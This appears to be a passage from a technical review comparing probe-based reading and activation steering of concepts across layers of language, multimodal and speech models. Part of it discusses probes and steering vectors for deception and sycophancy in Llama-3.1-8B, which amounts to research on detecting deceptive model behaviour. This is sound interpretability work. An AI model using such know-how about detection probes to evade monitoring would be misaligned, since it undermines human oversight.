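The hand-picked detection direction steered the model to some extent. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 with a coefficient of 15 reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, without making the model refuse any of the 50 real questions. Other interventions based on good detectors had no effect on refusals, including switching off the 500 neurons in one layer that best separated fake from real.

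#### A case where one vector does both jobs

For comparison, Galeone and colleagues studied how the same model formats JSON, a structured data format. When they asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in the markers that open and close a code block. They subtracted the output row for the code-block marker from the row for an opening brace. The resulting vector separated the two formats, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 with a coefficient of 3.5 removed the markers from the responses to all 32 test queries. None of 100 random directions did so.

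This success is not very surprising, because the choice depends almost entirely on whether the first token is a brace or a marker, and the vector is the difference between the output rows for those two tokens. Adding it near the end of the model raises one token's score relative to the other's almost by definition. Even here, a direction learned from activations didn't match the one that steers. The mean difference between activations with and without the markers was nearly at right angles to the steering vector.

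#### A partial repair

Galeone and colleagues also tried to combine detecting and refusing. They took the detection direction d and the part of the refusal direction at a right angle to it, r, both with length 1, and rotated from one towards the other:

v(θ) = cos θ · d + sin θ · r

At 15 degrees, the resulting direction is 0.97 of d plus 0.26 of r. Steering with this direction at a coefficient of 15 raised refusals of questions about obviously invented names from 40% to 73%. For less obvious inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", refusals rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

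These gains are useful, but the rotation may not have caused them, because on these harder questions the paper compares the rotated vector only with no steering. In an earlier trial on 20 fake questions, where each question counts for five percentage points, the model refused 85% with the unrotated detection direction, 90% with the 15-degree rotation, and 80% with the pure r direction.

#### The authors' warning about the cosine

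Galeone and colleagues found that a low cosine between a detecting direction and a steering direction does not predict that steering will fail. The cosine between a mean difference and the steering direction was close to chance for both behaviours, yet output format was easy to steer. The alignment for format had seemed perfect because the same vector was used as both the detecting and the steering direction.

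They add that there is no single detection direction to measure from. The hand-picked direction and the mean difference both separated fake from real almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with a cosine of 0.20, refused all the fake questions without any steering, so similar angles can accompany opposite behaviour.

One proposed test is whether a direction that steers a behaviour can also detect it. The format vector detected its behaviour with an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction reached only about 0.7 on fake and real questions. The test is plausible, but the evidence for it covers only two behaviours. It also requires a steering direction that already works, so someone who only has a probe can't use it to decide whether the probe's direction is worth adding.

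### Removing a direction instead of adding it

Researchers can also test a direction by removing each activation's component along it and checking whether the model can still do the task.

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, did this with questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. Gemma 2 2B answered 42% of them correctly. A probe at layer 1 predicted a date's position in the year with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Removing the probe's directions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing random directions. The researchers then searched the same layer for the four-dimensional subspace whose removal would harm performance most. Removing it lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. The average angle between this subspace and the probe's directions was 88 degrees, about what would be expected by chance.

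They explain the gap by extending the Gaussian example. The best reading direction depends on how the activations vary and how they relate to the date. The most damaging direction depends on how sensitive the model's output is to changes in the activation, which the later layers determine. The two directions need not match. The same argument applies to the difference of means, which also depends only on the activations.

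The measurements are consistent with a probe that relies on low-variance directions. Four probe directions accounted for about 3% of an activation's length, slightly less than four random directions (4%) and much less than the damaging subspace (19%). A probe can even be accurate on an untrained model. In Pythia 1.4B, another open model, a date probe reached an R² of 0.956 while the model's weights were still random, so the model could not have been using dates for anything.

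The damaging subspace is harder to interpret. Because the search was for maximum damage, it may have found a way to break the model's answers rather than the place where the model handles durations. After the removal, none of the answers began with a readable whole number, and the loss on the correct answer (minus the log of its probability) rose by about 69. Guessing evenly among all 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5, so the edit did more than remove information about dates. The damage was still fairly specific, since accuracy on 240 prompts unrelated to calendars fell by about a thirteenth as much on average.

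The effect of removing a direction also may not predict the effect of steering along it. Fadnavis and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many learned directions called features. Amplifying a feature close to the probe's direction, which could be removed with little harm, made the model list months. Adding as many as 100 features aligned with the subspace whose removal was damaging left the loss on duration questions almost unchanged.

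#### When removal leaves the information in place

If removing a probe's direction has no effect, the model may have the same information elsewhere. In a minimal example from Jiang, an activation holds the same value twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second copy, and so can the model.

Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones so far. In one model, a probe scored 0.987 before the removal, and a new probe scored 0.988 after it. Jiang then removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe did better than guessing, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. Across two tasks and five kinds of model, removing a single direction took away at most 5% of the accuracy above chance. Removing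 the whole set took away between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten cases, whereas removing equally many random directions took away at most 4%.

Gemma might likewise store dates in more than one place. But Fadnavis and colleagues report that LEACE, a method that aims to remove everything a linear probe could use, also caused no drop in accuracy, so a second linear copy at the same layer is a less likely explanation.

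Some probe directions do affect the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the direction of a truth probe at layer 20, which changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The study then split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction changed the behaviour on 6.8% of statements. Removing 16 that were aligned with the probe and also affected the output changed it on 12.1%, and removing random features changed it on 0.7%. The probe's direction seems to combine parts that the model uses with parts that mainly help classification, much as the Gaussian example suggests.

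Where the edit is made also matters. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models that process sequences of brackets. Removing probe-aligned directions from the residual stream had weak effects. Removing them from the queries and keys, the vectors that attention heads compare to decide which tokens to attend to, reduced attention to the most recent unclosed bracket by 0.78 to 0.89. As with Genadi and colleagues' sycophancy directions, information may still be useful elsewhere in the model when editing it in the residual stream fails.

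### Errors that a probe can read but steering can't fix

A model can refuse or agree in its first few words. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use steering for a harder task, correcting wrong answers to medical exam questions. Liu focused on questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got right in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning, and calls these errors "overthinking".

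A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other". Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy at layer 17.

Liu then tried 29 set-ups on 1,273 test questions. The set-ups included mean differences, probe weights, edits at up to five layers and projections onto up to five dimensions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with a mean difference matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering with the component shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. In the conditions Liu examined more closely, the edits changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, so they were strong enough to matter. A single test of this size could easily miss a gain of one or two points,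 but a large correction in any of these set-ups is unlikely.

The study also shows how different the two kinds of direction can be. For three types of error, the mean differences were very similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.82, while the probe weights were much more distinct, with average cosines between 0.23 and 0.54. The probes probably gave less weight to what all the errors had in common, as Σ⁻¹ does in the Gaussian example. Both methods classified the errors about equally well, at 51.5% and 51.2%, where guessing gives 33.3%, and the probe directions didn't correct any more answers than the mean differences did.

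Liu's main explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs. About 88% of the vector's squared length lies along the shared direction between wrong and right answers. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Liu acknowledges that the direction might be necessary for correct reasoning, which would also explain the loss of accuracy.

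By contrast, Liu reports that a refusal vector is nearly orthogonal to this shared direction and suggests that such separation may predict whether steering works. This is weak evidence, because nearly any unrelated vector in 4,096 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal to it. The refusal vector also had only a mild effect. At the best setting, it raised refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline prompts, and steering in the opposite direction had no clear effect.

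The probe may also detect the result of a mistake made earlier in the reasoning, which adding its direction wouldn't undo. Liu took most of the activations from the last token of the finished answer, where the probe reached its 71.6%. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy was only 54.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Vectors taken from the end of the question gave changes of +0.2 to +1.6 points, none distinguishable from zero.

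Some of the errors could be corrected, since taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised overall accuracy by 7.4 points. Liu also trained a small non-linear network to compute a separate edit for each activation at layer 16, using the same labelled examples as the linear methods. Its edits raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 answers and making 104 wrong. The gain is small and comes from one experiment, but it suggests that part of the problem was using the same vector for every question.

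## Does the layer that reads a concept best also steer it best?

Researchers who edit facts in language models faced a similar question before anyone compared probing and steering layer by layer. They change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such edits work best in the layers that carry the original fact.

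Causal Tracing is a method for locating a fact in a language model. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then copy activations from the run without noise into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

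"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) reports edits to 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, using ROME, which rewrites part of one layer's MLP. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, facts with stronger causal tracing results were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

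Tracing had little to explain partly because ROME rarely failed. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But this can't be the whole reason, because across four editing methods and five versions of the task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues conclude that where a model carries a fact and where to intervene are different questions. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute.

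This result is only a parallel, because it concerns Causal Tracing and weight editing rather than probing and steering. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) is a closer test. It repeats Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the attention heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a comparison missing from the original paper, between heads chosen by probe accuracy and heads chosen at random.

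With difference-of-means vectors, editing the 16 heads with the most accurate probes made Alpaca-7B clearly more truthful and informative than editing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then trained the edits instead of computing them from averages, adjusting them until the model preferred truthful answers to untruthful ones. Trained edits at random heads were often as good as trained edits at the heads chosen by probe, and about as good as fine-tuning the model. When only one head was edited, five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched fine-tuning, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

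So the heads with poor probes could influence truthfulness, but the difference of means didn't produce a useful vector there. Wang and Veitch suggest that the vector is noisier where the two groups of activations overlap more. Probe accuracy may indicate where the data yield a good vector rather than where the model is easiest to influence. It is still useful for choosing where to steer when the vector comes from the same data. This gives assumption 3 some support for attention heads, although the recipe steers the residual stream.

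### Emotion in three multimodal models

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured reading and steering at every layer of three "omni-modal" models, which accept text, audio and images. It used 375 examples of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, divided equally among the emotions and the three types of input.

Their measure of reading differs from the recipe's. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, their main model, they trained one probe on audio and another on images, tested both on text, and averaged the two accuracies at each layer. The probes reached 0.558 and 0.568, compared with 0.20 for guessing. A probe trained and tested on text could be most accurate at a different layer.

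For steering, they subtracted the average neutral activation from the average activation for an emotion, then removed the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most. They scaled the result to 12% of the length of the activation it was added to. A separate classifier estimated how likely the generated text was to express the emotion. They measured the steering effect as the change in that probability.

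The best layer for reading was far from the best layer for steering in all three models. Reading was best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-Omni, at 25 and 15 in Phi-4-Multimodal, and at 10 and 19 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Wang, Dang and colleagues conclude that choosing the steering layer by probe accuracy is a mistake, and recommend a relative depth of about 0.5 to 0.75 instead.

#### How large the gap is

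Adding vectors at four layers at once (10, 14, 18 and 22) raised the probability of joy by 0.549, while steering at layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. The paper's most prominent figure, that steering in the right place is about 26 times as strong, compares these two results, which differ in the number of layers steered as well as their location. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27.

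Even the sevenfold figure is uncertain, because each condition used only 30 prompts. The 95% interval ran from −0.004 to 0.313 for layer 18 and from −0.078 to 0.128 for layer 27. Both intervals include zero, and the ratio is unreliable because the layer 27 effect, its denominator, could be zero. A random vector at layer 27 gave 0.019, almost the same as the joy vector.

A sweep of all 28 layers, with 100 generated texts for each combination of layer, emotion and strength, is better evidence that the layer matters. The effect of steering was close to zero in the first six layers and the last three. It peaked at layer 18 for joy (0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (0.040), so the result depends mostly on joy. When GPT-5.5 judged texts from the four-layer edit, joy rose by 0.246, but sadness and anger rose by only 0.023 and 0.024.

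The comparison is also weaker evidence against the recipe than it seems. The researchers count layers from zero, so layer 27 is the last one in Qwen2.5-Omni, where few people would choose to steer. The probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering. Picking the earliest layer with nearly the best accuracy would have worked well in this model.

#### Two tests of the same claim

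The researchers decided in advance that either of two results would count as a dissociation between reading and steering. One was a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across the layers. None of the three models met this criterion. The correlations were 0.45 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.55 in Phi-4 and 0.36 in MiniCPM, so layers that read emotion better also tended to steer it better.

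The other criterion required the two peaks to be at least five layers apart. All three models passed, with gaps of 7, 10 and 9 layers. But noise can easily shift the position of a peak, especially if the curve is nearly flat around it. If noise alone determined the positions of both peaks, they would be at least five layers apart 70% to 77% of the time in models of these sizes.

The evidence is similarly weak for the claim that steering peaks in the same band in every architecture. The three peaks lie between depths 0.48 and 0.74, but three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. Steering MiniCPM at four layers in and around this band raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero, so the peak in that model is weak evidence of where steering works best.

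### Why steering might peak before reading

Wang, Dang and colleagues attribute the gap to the layer at which the model selects particular words. They applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Omni as it processed 30 prompts for each of three emotions. The word for the emotion entered the 50 highest-scoring tokens at a median of layer 23. Up to layer 22, it typically ranked around ten-thousandth.

Steering peaks at about layer 19, the probe reaches 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, and the emotion word appears at layer 23. This order suggests that layer 19 already represents the emotion, but later layers can still develop it in different ways. By layer 27, the model has turned the emotion into scores for particular tokens, so a probe can read it easily but an edit comes too late.

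*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) found a similar delay in three text-only models given prompts containing a rule about when an action was safe. A probe could read the conclusion at a depth of 0.31 to 0.39, but the corresponding choice didn't become stable in the logit lens until 0.73 to 0.77. The two measurements use different tokens, so some of the delay may come from passing the conclusion from one token to the other.

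The timing in Qwen2.5-Omni is less exact than the three numbers make it look. The researchers predicted that steering would peak within four layers of the point where the emotion word appears, and the distance was exactly four. Elsewhere in the paper, the combined steering peak is at layer 18 or 20, depending on the coefficient, and the prediction would have failed with a peak at layer 18.

They also turned the explanation into a formula:

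steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here probe(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and L_max is the number of the last layer. The left-hand factor is positive only where accuracy exceeds a threshold θ. The right-hand factor shrinks as fewer layers remain and reaches zero when τ layers are left. Steering should therefore work best where the model already represents the concept and still has enough layers left to use it.

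The researchers chose θ and τ separately for each model. The formula then gave layer 20 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which matched the measured peak, and layer 16 for Phi-4, where the measured peak was 15. This is weak support, since the researchers could adjust two numbers to match a single peak in each model. The fitted values also differ greatly between the models, with τ at 0 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 14 for Phi-4. Phi-4's value implies that steering it has no effect from layer 17 onwards.

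For MiniCPM, the formula gave layer 10, nine layers before the measured steering peak. Whatever the values of θ and τ, the formula can't place the best steering layer after the layer where the probe is most accurate, but that is where it was in MiniCPM. After the probe's peak, accuracy is never higher and the number of remaining layers keeps falling, so the product of the two must fall. Wang, Dang and colleagues propose that steering has no effect before some minimum depth in each model, but they have no independent way to measure that depth.

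### Three behaviours in one text model

Bajwa and Poesio also found that the best layer for steering came before the best layer for reading, for two of the three behaviours they studied in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three behaviours were sycophancy, deception and "high-stakes awareness", the recognition that a lot depends on the situation. In each deception pair, the same unfinished fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", follows an instruction to be honest in one prompt and deceptive in the other. The high-stakes pairs contrast user requests, such as help with designing a park and help with a dam that may fail.

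For reading, they chose the earliest layer where a difference-of-means probe had its highest AUROC. For steering, they looked for the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect on the model's answer to a yes/no question. The model read a transcript without the behaviour and then answered whether the behaviour was present. The researchers added the vector only to the transcript's tokens and recorded the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no".

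They converted this difference into a normalised indirect effect, which is the fraction of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts that steering closes. Suppose the difference is −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.2 for deceptive ones. If steering moves the honest transcripts to −0.2, it closes 0.4 of the 0.8 gap, so the effect is 0.5. An effect of 1 would mean that steering moved them to 0.2, the same value as real deceptive transcripts.

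For deception, reading worked best at layer 12 and steering at layers 11–15. For high-stakes awareness and sycophancy, reading worked best at layers 20 and 19, respectively, but steering worked best at layers 6–10. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the best reading layer is later when detecting the concept takes more inference. Detecting sycophancy, for example, requires comparing the reply with the truth of the user's claim.

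The yes/no question itself may favour early layers. The model answers at the end of the prompt, after the steered transcript, so attention has to carry the change from the transcript to the answer. An edit in a late layer leaves few layers in which this can happen. *Line of Sight* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model that takes images and text, where adding vectors at the image tokens worked better in earlier layers. Wiping out those tokens' activations after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the text, apparently because the model had already moved the relevant image information to other tokens.

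#### The model's judgement and its behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio compared the yes/no answer with their 1-to-10 ratings of steered replies. Steering often changed the answer without a matching change in what the model wrote.

On real conversations, the difference-of-means vector for high stakes had an effect of 1.34 on the yes/no question at a coefficient of 2. The model judged ordinary conversations to be high-stakes, but the rating of its own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On prompts like those used to find the vector, the rating rose more, from 4.08 to 7.54. For deception in role-playing scenarios, a coefficient of 2 moved the yes/no answer by 0.35 and left the rating at 6.71.

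For sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions. On arithmetic questions, the vector at a coefficient of 1 made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, with an effect of −0.92, but raised the sycophancy rating of the model's own replies to above 9. The rating was close to 1 at coefficients of 0.5 and 2, so the increase depended on one setting, and each rating averaged only 24 replies.

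The reported steering layers are therefore the best for changing how the model judges a transcript. Bajwa and Poesio steered generation only at those layers, so steering at another layer might have changed the replies more. Early layers can change behaviour, though, as Buchan's vector greatly reduced sycophantic agreement when added at layer 8 of a similar Llama model.

#### Probe weights and pooling

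The same experiments show how much the direction depends on the way researchers combine a text's tokens. A difference-of-means or logistic regression direction can come from the last token or from the average over all tokens. Bajwa and Poesio also trained an attention probe, a logistic regression probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression over all tokens detected the behaviour best on new kinds of text. Its AUROCs were 0.722 for deception and 0.774 for high stakes, compared with 0.679 and 0.737 for the difference of means over the same tokens. In steering, however, the difference of means moved the yes/no answer most, followed by the attention probe. Ordinary logistic regression, the kind of probe whose weights the recipe uses for steering, had the least effect. On one set of deception scenarios, adding its direction pushed the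 answer slightly the wrong way (−0.087 at a coefficient of 2).

For sycophancy, the difference of means at the last token was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions, while the attention probe's direction steered the yes/no answer most consistently. This is probably because the example replies share a template and differ only near the end, where they name the right or wrong answer. Averaging over all tokens dilutes this difference, but the attention probe can learn to focus on it. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with any last-token direction, so their results don't show whether the best detector of sycophancy can also steer it.

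Both layer choices used the difference of means, which may have disadvantaged the other methods. The results still suggest that a different set of examples or way of pooling could change which layer reads best, even for the same model and concept.

### Speech models

The relation between reading and steering can also vary within a single study that measures one outcome. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) examined three speech recognition models that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Each model has 24 layers in the part that processes sound. The researchers trained probes to recognise a speaker's sex, age group and accent, then steered recordings from the group with more errors towards the group with fewer. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong.

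In the speech model Whisper, the accuracy of a probe for the speaker's sex had almost no correlation across layers with the benefit of steering with a difference of means (rank correlation 0.004). The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For the speaker's age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

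The correlation may be near zero mainly because steering changed the outcome so little. The clearest reductions in Whisper's error rate for sex were only 0.22 to 0.24 percentage points, so noise could easily change the ranking of layers. The largest reduction in any follow-up test was 0.68 points, from 11.96% to 11.27%, for just 36 recordings of Spanish speakers.

Bourrel and colleagues also checked whether steering had moved the activations as intended. In the third model, Wav2Vec2, they added a probe direction at layer 4, and the share of male speakers that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%. The error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the last layer, the probe classified speakers almost the same way with and without steering.

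In Whisper, by contrast, a change of the same size persisted to the last layer, where the probe still classified 96.53% of the steered male speakers as female. But the error rate fell by only 0.24 points, so the model apparently made little use of the gender information to recognise words.

### When every layer reads almost perfectly

Probe accuracy often differs too little between layers to identify a meaningful best reading layer. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio's AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. They chose layer 12 because it was the earliest with a perfect score, and this layer fell within the best steering block. If they had chosen the latest layer with an AUROC of at least 0.996, they would have picked layer 20, five layers after the block. The agreement between reading and steering for deception therefore depends partly on how they chose among layers with nearly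 equal scores.

Accuracy saturates because once the two groups hardly overlap, moving them further apart prevents few additional mistakes. Suppose both groups are normally distributed along the probe's direction, with their centres 6 standard deviations apart at one layer and 8 at another. With the threshold halfway between the centres, the probe makes about one error in 740 examples at the first layer and one in 32,000 at the second. On a test set of 200 examples, it would usually score 100% at both.

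When probes at several layers are close to 100% accurate, chance can decide which one ranks highest. If a probe is right 99% of the time, its measured accuracy on 200 examples has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A difference between 98.5% and 99.5% may therefore be due to chance, and picking the layer with the highest of 32 such scores partly selects for luck.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, shows that two layers can be similar for detecting concepts but differ for steering them. In Gemma-2-2B, difference-of-means directions detected the concepts about equally well at layers 10 and 20, with average AUROCs of 0.948 and 0.946. Their steering score, which combines expression of the concept with relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.297 at layer 10 to 0.178 at layer 20. Probe weights steered poorly at both layers, scoring 0.095 and 0.091.

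Flat curves are common for harmful requests too. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared 12 models from four families. In three families, the AUROC of linear probes exceeded 0.92 from the early layers and then stayed close to its maximum. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, the probes' AUROC dropped below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while that of an angle-based method stayed above 0.95 over the same layers. So even a clear dip in a reading curve may be due to the reading method rather than missing information.

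In other cases, a layer that reads well doesn't steer at all. Adding probe weights only at layer 9, the layer chosen in *Stories in Space*, didn't change the model's behaviour. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) could read a dimension called "audience expertise" almost perfectly, but steering it had no effect on the output.

One alternative is to rank layers by d′, the gap between the two classes' means divided by the spread within the classes, which keeps increasing after accuracy reaches 100%. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions.

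### Does the outcome explain the disagreement?

The studies disagree about where steering works best, but they also measured different things. The table shows the layers, with depth in brackets.

| Study | Model and concept | Reads best | Steers best | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | Emotion in generated text |
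| Wang, Dang and colleagues | Phi-4-Multimodal, emotion | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | Emotion in generated text |
| Wang, Dang and colleagues | MiniCPM-o, emotion | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | Emotion in generated text |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B, deception | 12 (0.38) | 11–15 (0.34–0.47) | Yes/no answer about a transcript |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B, high stakes | 20 (0.63) | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) | Yes/no answer about a transcript |
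| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 19 (0.59) | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) | Yes/no answer about a transcript |
| Bourrel and colleagues | Whisper, speaker's sex | 9 (0.38) | 23 (0.96) | Word error rate |
| Bourrel and colleagues | HuBERT, speaker's age | 13 (0.54) | 12 (0.50) | Word error rate |
| *AxBench* | Gemma-2-2B, 500 concepts | 10 and 20 about equal (0.38, 0.77) | 10 of the two tested (0.38) | Rated text |
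| Billa | Gemma-2-2B, one-token facts | 23–25, by logit lens (0.88–0.96) | Late layers, such as 22 (0.85) | Probability of the next token |
| Hundia and colleagues | Three models, five behaviours | Highest d′, varies | At or near the highest d′ for most behaviours | Multiple-choice accuracy |

Differences in the outcome measured plausibly explain some of the differences in where steering peaks. Billa measured the probability of a single answer token, and steering worked only in late layers, where the logit lens already revealed the answer for some prompts. In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, steering peaked before the emotion word appeared. Raising one token's score requires little further processing, so a late edit can do it directly. Making a whole passage joyful affects many different words, and an earlier edit gives the model more layers in which to choose them. For a yes/no question about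 a steered transcript, the change also has to reach another token, which favours even earlier layers.

The choice of outcome measure can't explain why the best layers for reading and steering match in some cases but not others. Bajwa and Poesio asked the same kind of yes/no question about all three behaviours, yet the best layers matched only for deception. Bourrel and colleagues used the word error rate throughout, and the best layers were fourteen layers apart in one setting and one layer apart in another. The best reading layer also varies with factors unrelated to steering, including how complex the examples are, which tokens the probe uses and how close the probe's accuracy is to the ceiling.

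A cleaner test would steer one concept in one model at every layer and measure several outcomes each time. Bajwa and Poesio had most of what this test needs, but they compared layers using only the yes/no question. Repeating their sweep with ratings of the generated replies would show whether layers 6–10 are best for steering the model's own sycophancy or only for changing its judgment of someone else's.

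## What later layers do to an edit, and whether one layer is enough

Steering at different layers gives a fair comparison only if the edit is equally strong at each layer. Using the same coefficient doesn't ensure this, because in most models activations grow in norm from layer to layer. Whether a change at one layer carries through to the output (assumption 4) therefore depends partly on its size relative to the activation.

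### The same vector at different depths

A steering vector of length 10 is 50% as long as an activation of length 20, but 10% as long as one of length 100. If the vector is at a right angle to the activation, adding it turns the shorter activation by about 27 degrees and the longer one by about 6.

The angle matters because attention and the MLP usually rescale the stream to a standard length before using it, a step called normalisation. Adding the vector to the shorter activation increases its length to √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4. Rescaling it to 20 then shrinks the activation's original contents to 89% of their former size, compared with 99.5% for the longer activation. The same coefficient can therefore weaken everything else the model represents at an early layer but have very little effect at a late one.

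Activations grow because the residual stream is a running sum. If r is the stream and f is what the next layer adds, the new squared length is

‖r + f‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r·f + ‖f‖²

If every layer added a vector of length c at a right angle to the sum of the earlier ones, the residual stream would have length c√n after n layers, or 4c after 16. The length grows faster if the layers' outputs point partly along the stream, or if later layers add longer vectors. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports roughly exponential growth, with the average length in Llama-3.2-1B rising from 9.26 to 941.86. The paper gives the second figure for layer 31, but Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so at least one of these details is wrong.

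In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) measured activation lengths in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length grew quickly in the early layers, stayed fairly steady in the middle and rose sharply near the output. A fixed coefficient should therefore distort comparisons between neighbouring middle layers less than comparisons between a middle layer and one near either end.

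Some models avoid this growth by design. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far, which keeps the stream's typical length roughly constant. Researchers therefore need to measure the lengths in the model they want to steer.

A simple remedy is to set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) replaces the activation h with h + α‖h‖v, where v has length 1, and tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When α is 0.1, the added vector is one tenth as long as the activation at any layer of any model. The effect on behaviour can still differ, because some layers are more sensitive than others to a change of the same relative size.

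### Rotating the activation instead

Dang and Ngo keep the activation's length fixed by rotating it. They choose a plane defined by two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. The first, b₁, is a difference of means. The second, b₂, comes from the main direction shared by the mean differences at all layers, after removing its overlap with b₁. They rotate the part of the activation that lies in this plane by an angle θ and leave the rest alone:

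h′ = h_rest + R(θ) h_plane

where R(θ) is the rotation. The two parts are at right angles and the rotation doesn't change the length of either, so the total length stays the same. Suppose the part in the plane is (3, 4) and the rest has length 12. The total length is √(3² + 4² + 12²) = 13. Rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) leaves it at 13, whereas adding 2 along b₁ gives (5, 4) and a total length of about 13.6.

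Rotation also limits the strength of the edit. In this example, no angle can make the component along b₁ larger than 5, and if an activation has only a tiny component in the plane, rotating it changes almost nothing.

Dang and Ngo say that an earlier method, Angular Steering, doesn't preserve an activation's length, and they attribute much of their own method's advantage to this. Their proof shows that the earlier formula can change an activation when the angle is zero, but not that it changes the length. The formula replaces the part of the activation in the plane with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle, so the total length stays the same. In the example, an angle of zero gives (5, 0) in the plane, and the total length is still 13. The difference they measured must have another cause, perhaps that Angular Steering turns every activation to the same angle while their method turns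 every activation by the same amount. Their method also edits several layers, so its success doesn't show that one layer is enough.

### An edit that fades

An edit of a suitable size can still lose influence before it reaches the output. If the added vector keeps its length of 10 while the stream's length grows from 20 to 100, the vector's relative size falls from 50% to 10%, even if no layer counteracts it. The same happens to what the model's own layers add. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that layers each take about the same compute but have unequal influence on the stream because the stream grows in length.

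*Stories in Space* followed an edit through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model read short stories, and after each sentence the researchers asked it to rate emotions such as happiness and sadness from 0 to 10. They trained probes to predict these ratings from the activation at the last token of the story so far. At layer 9, the probes' typical error for emotions was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

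Adding the probe's happiness direction at a single layer didn't change the ratings. The predicted happiness rose at the edited layer, but probes at later layers showed that it returned to normal within a few layers. When the researchers steered layers 7 to 14 together, the increase lasted until the output.

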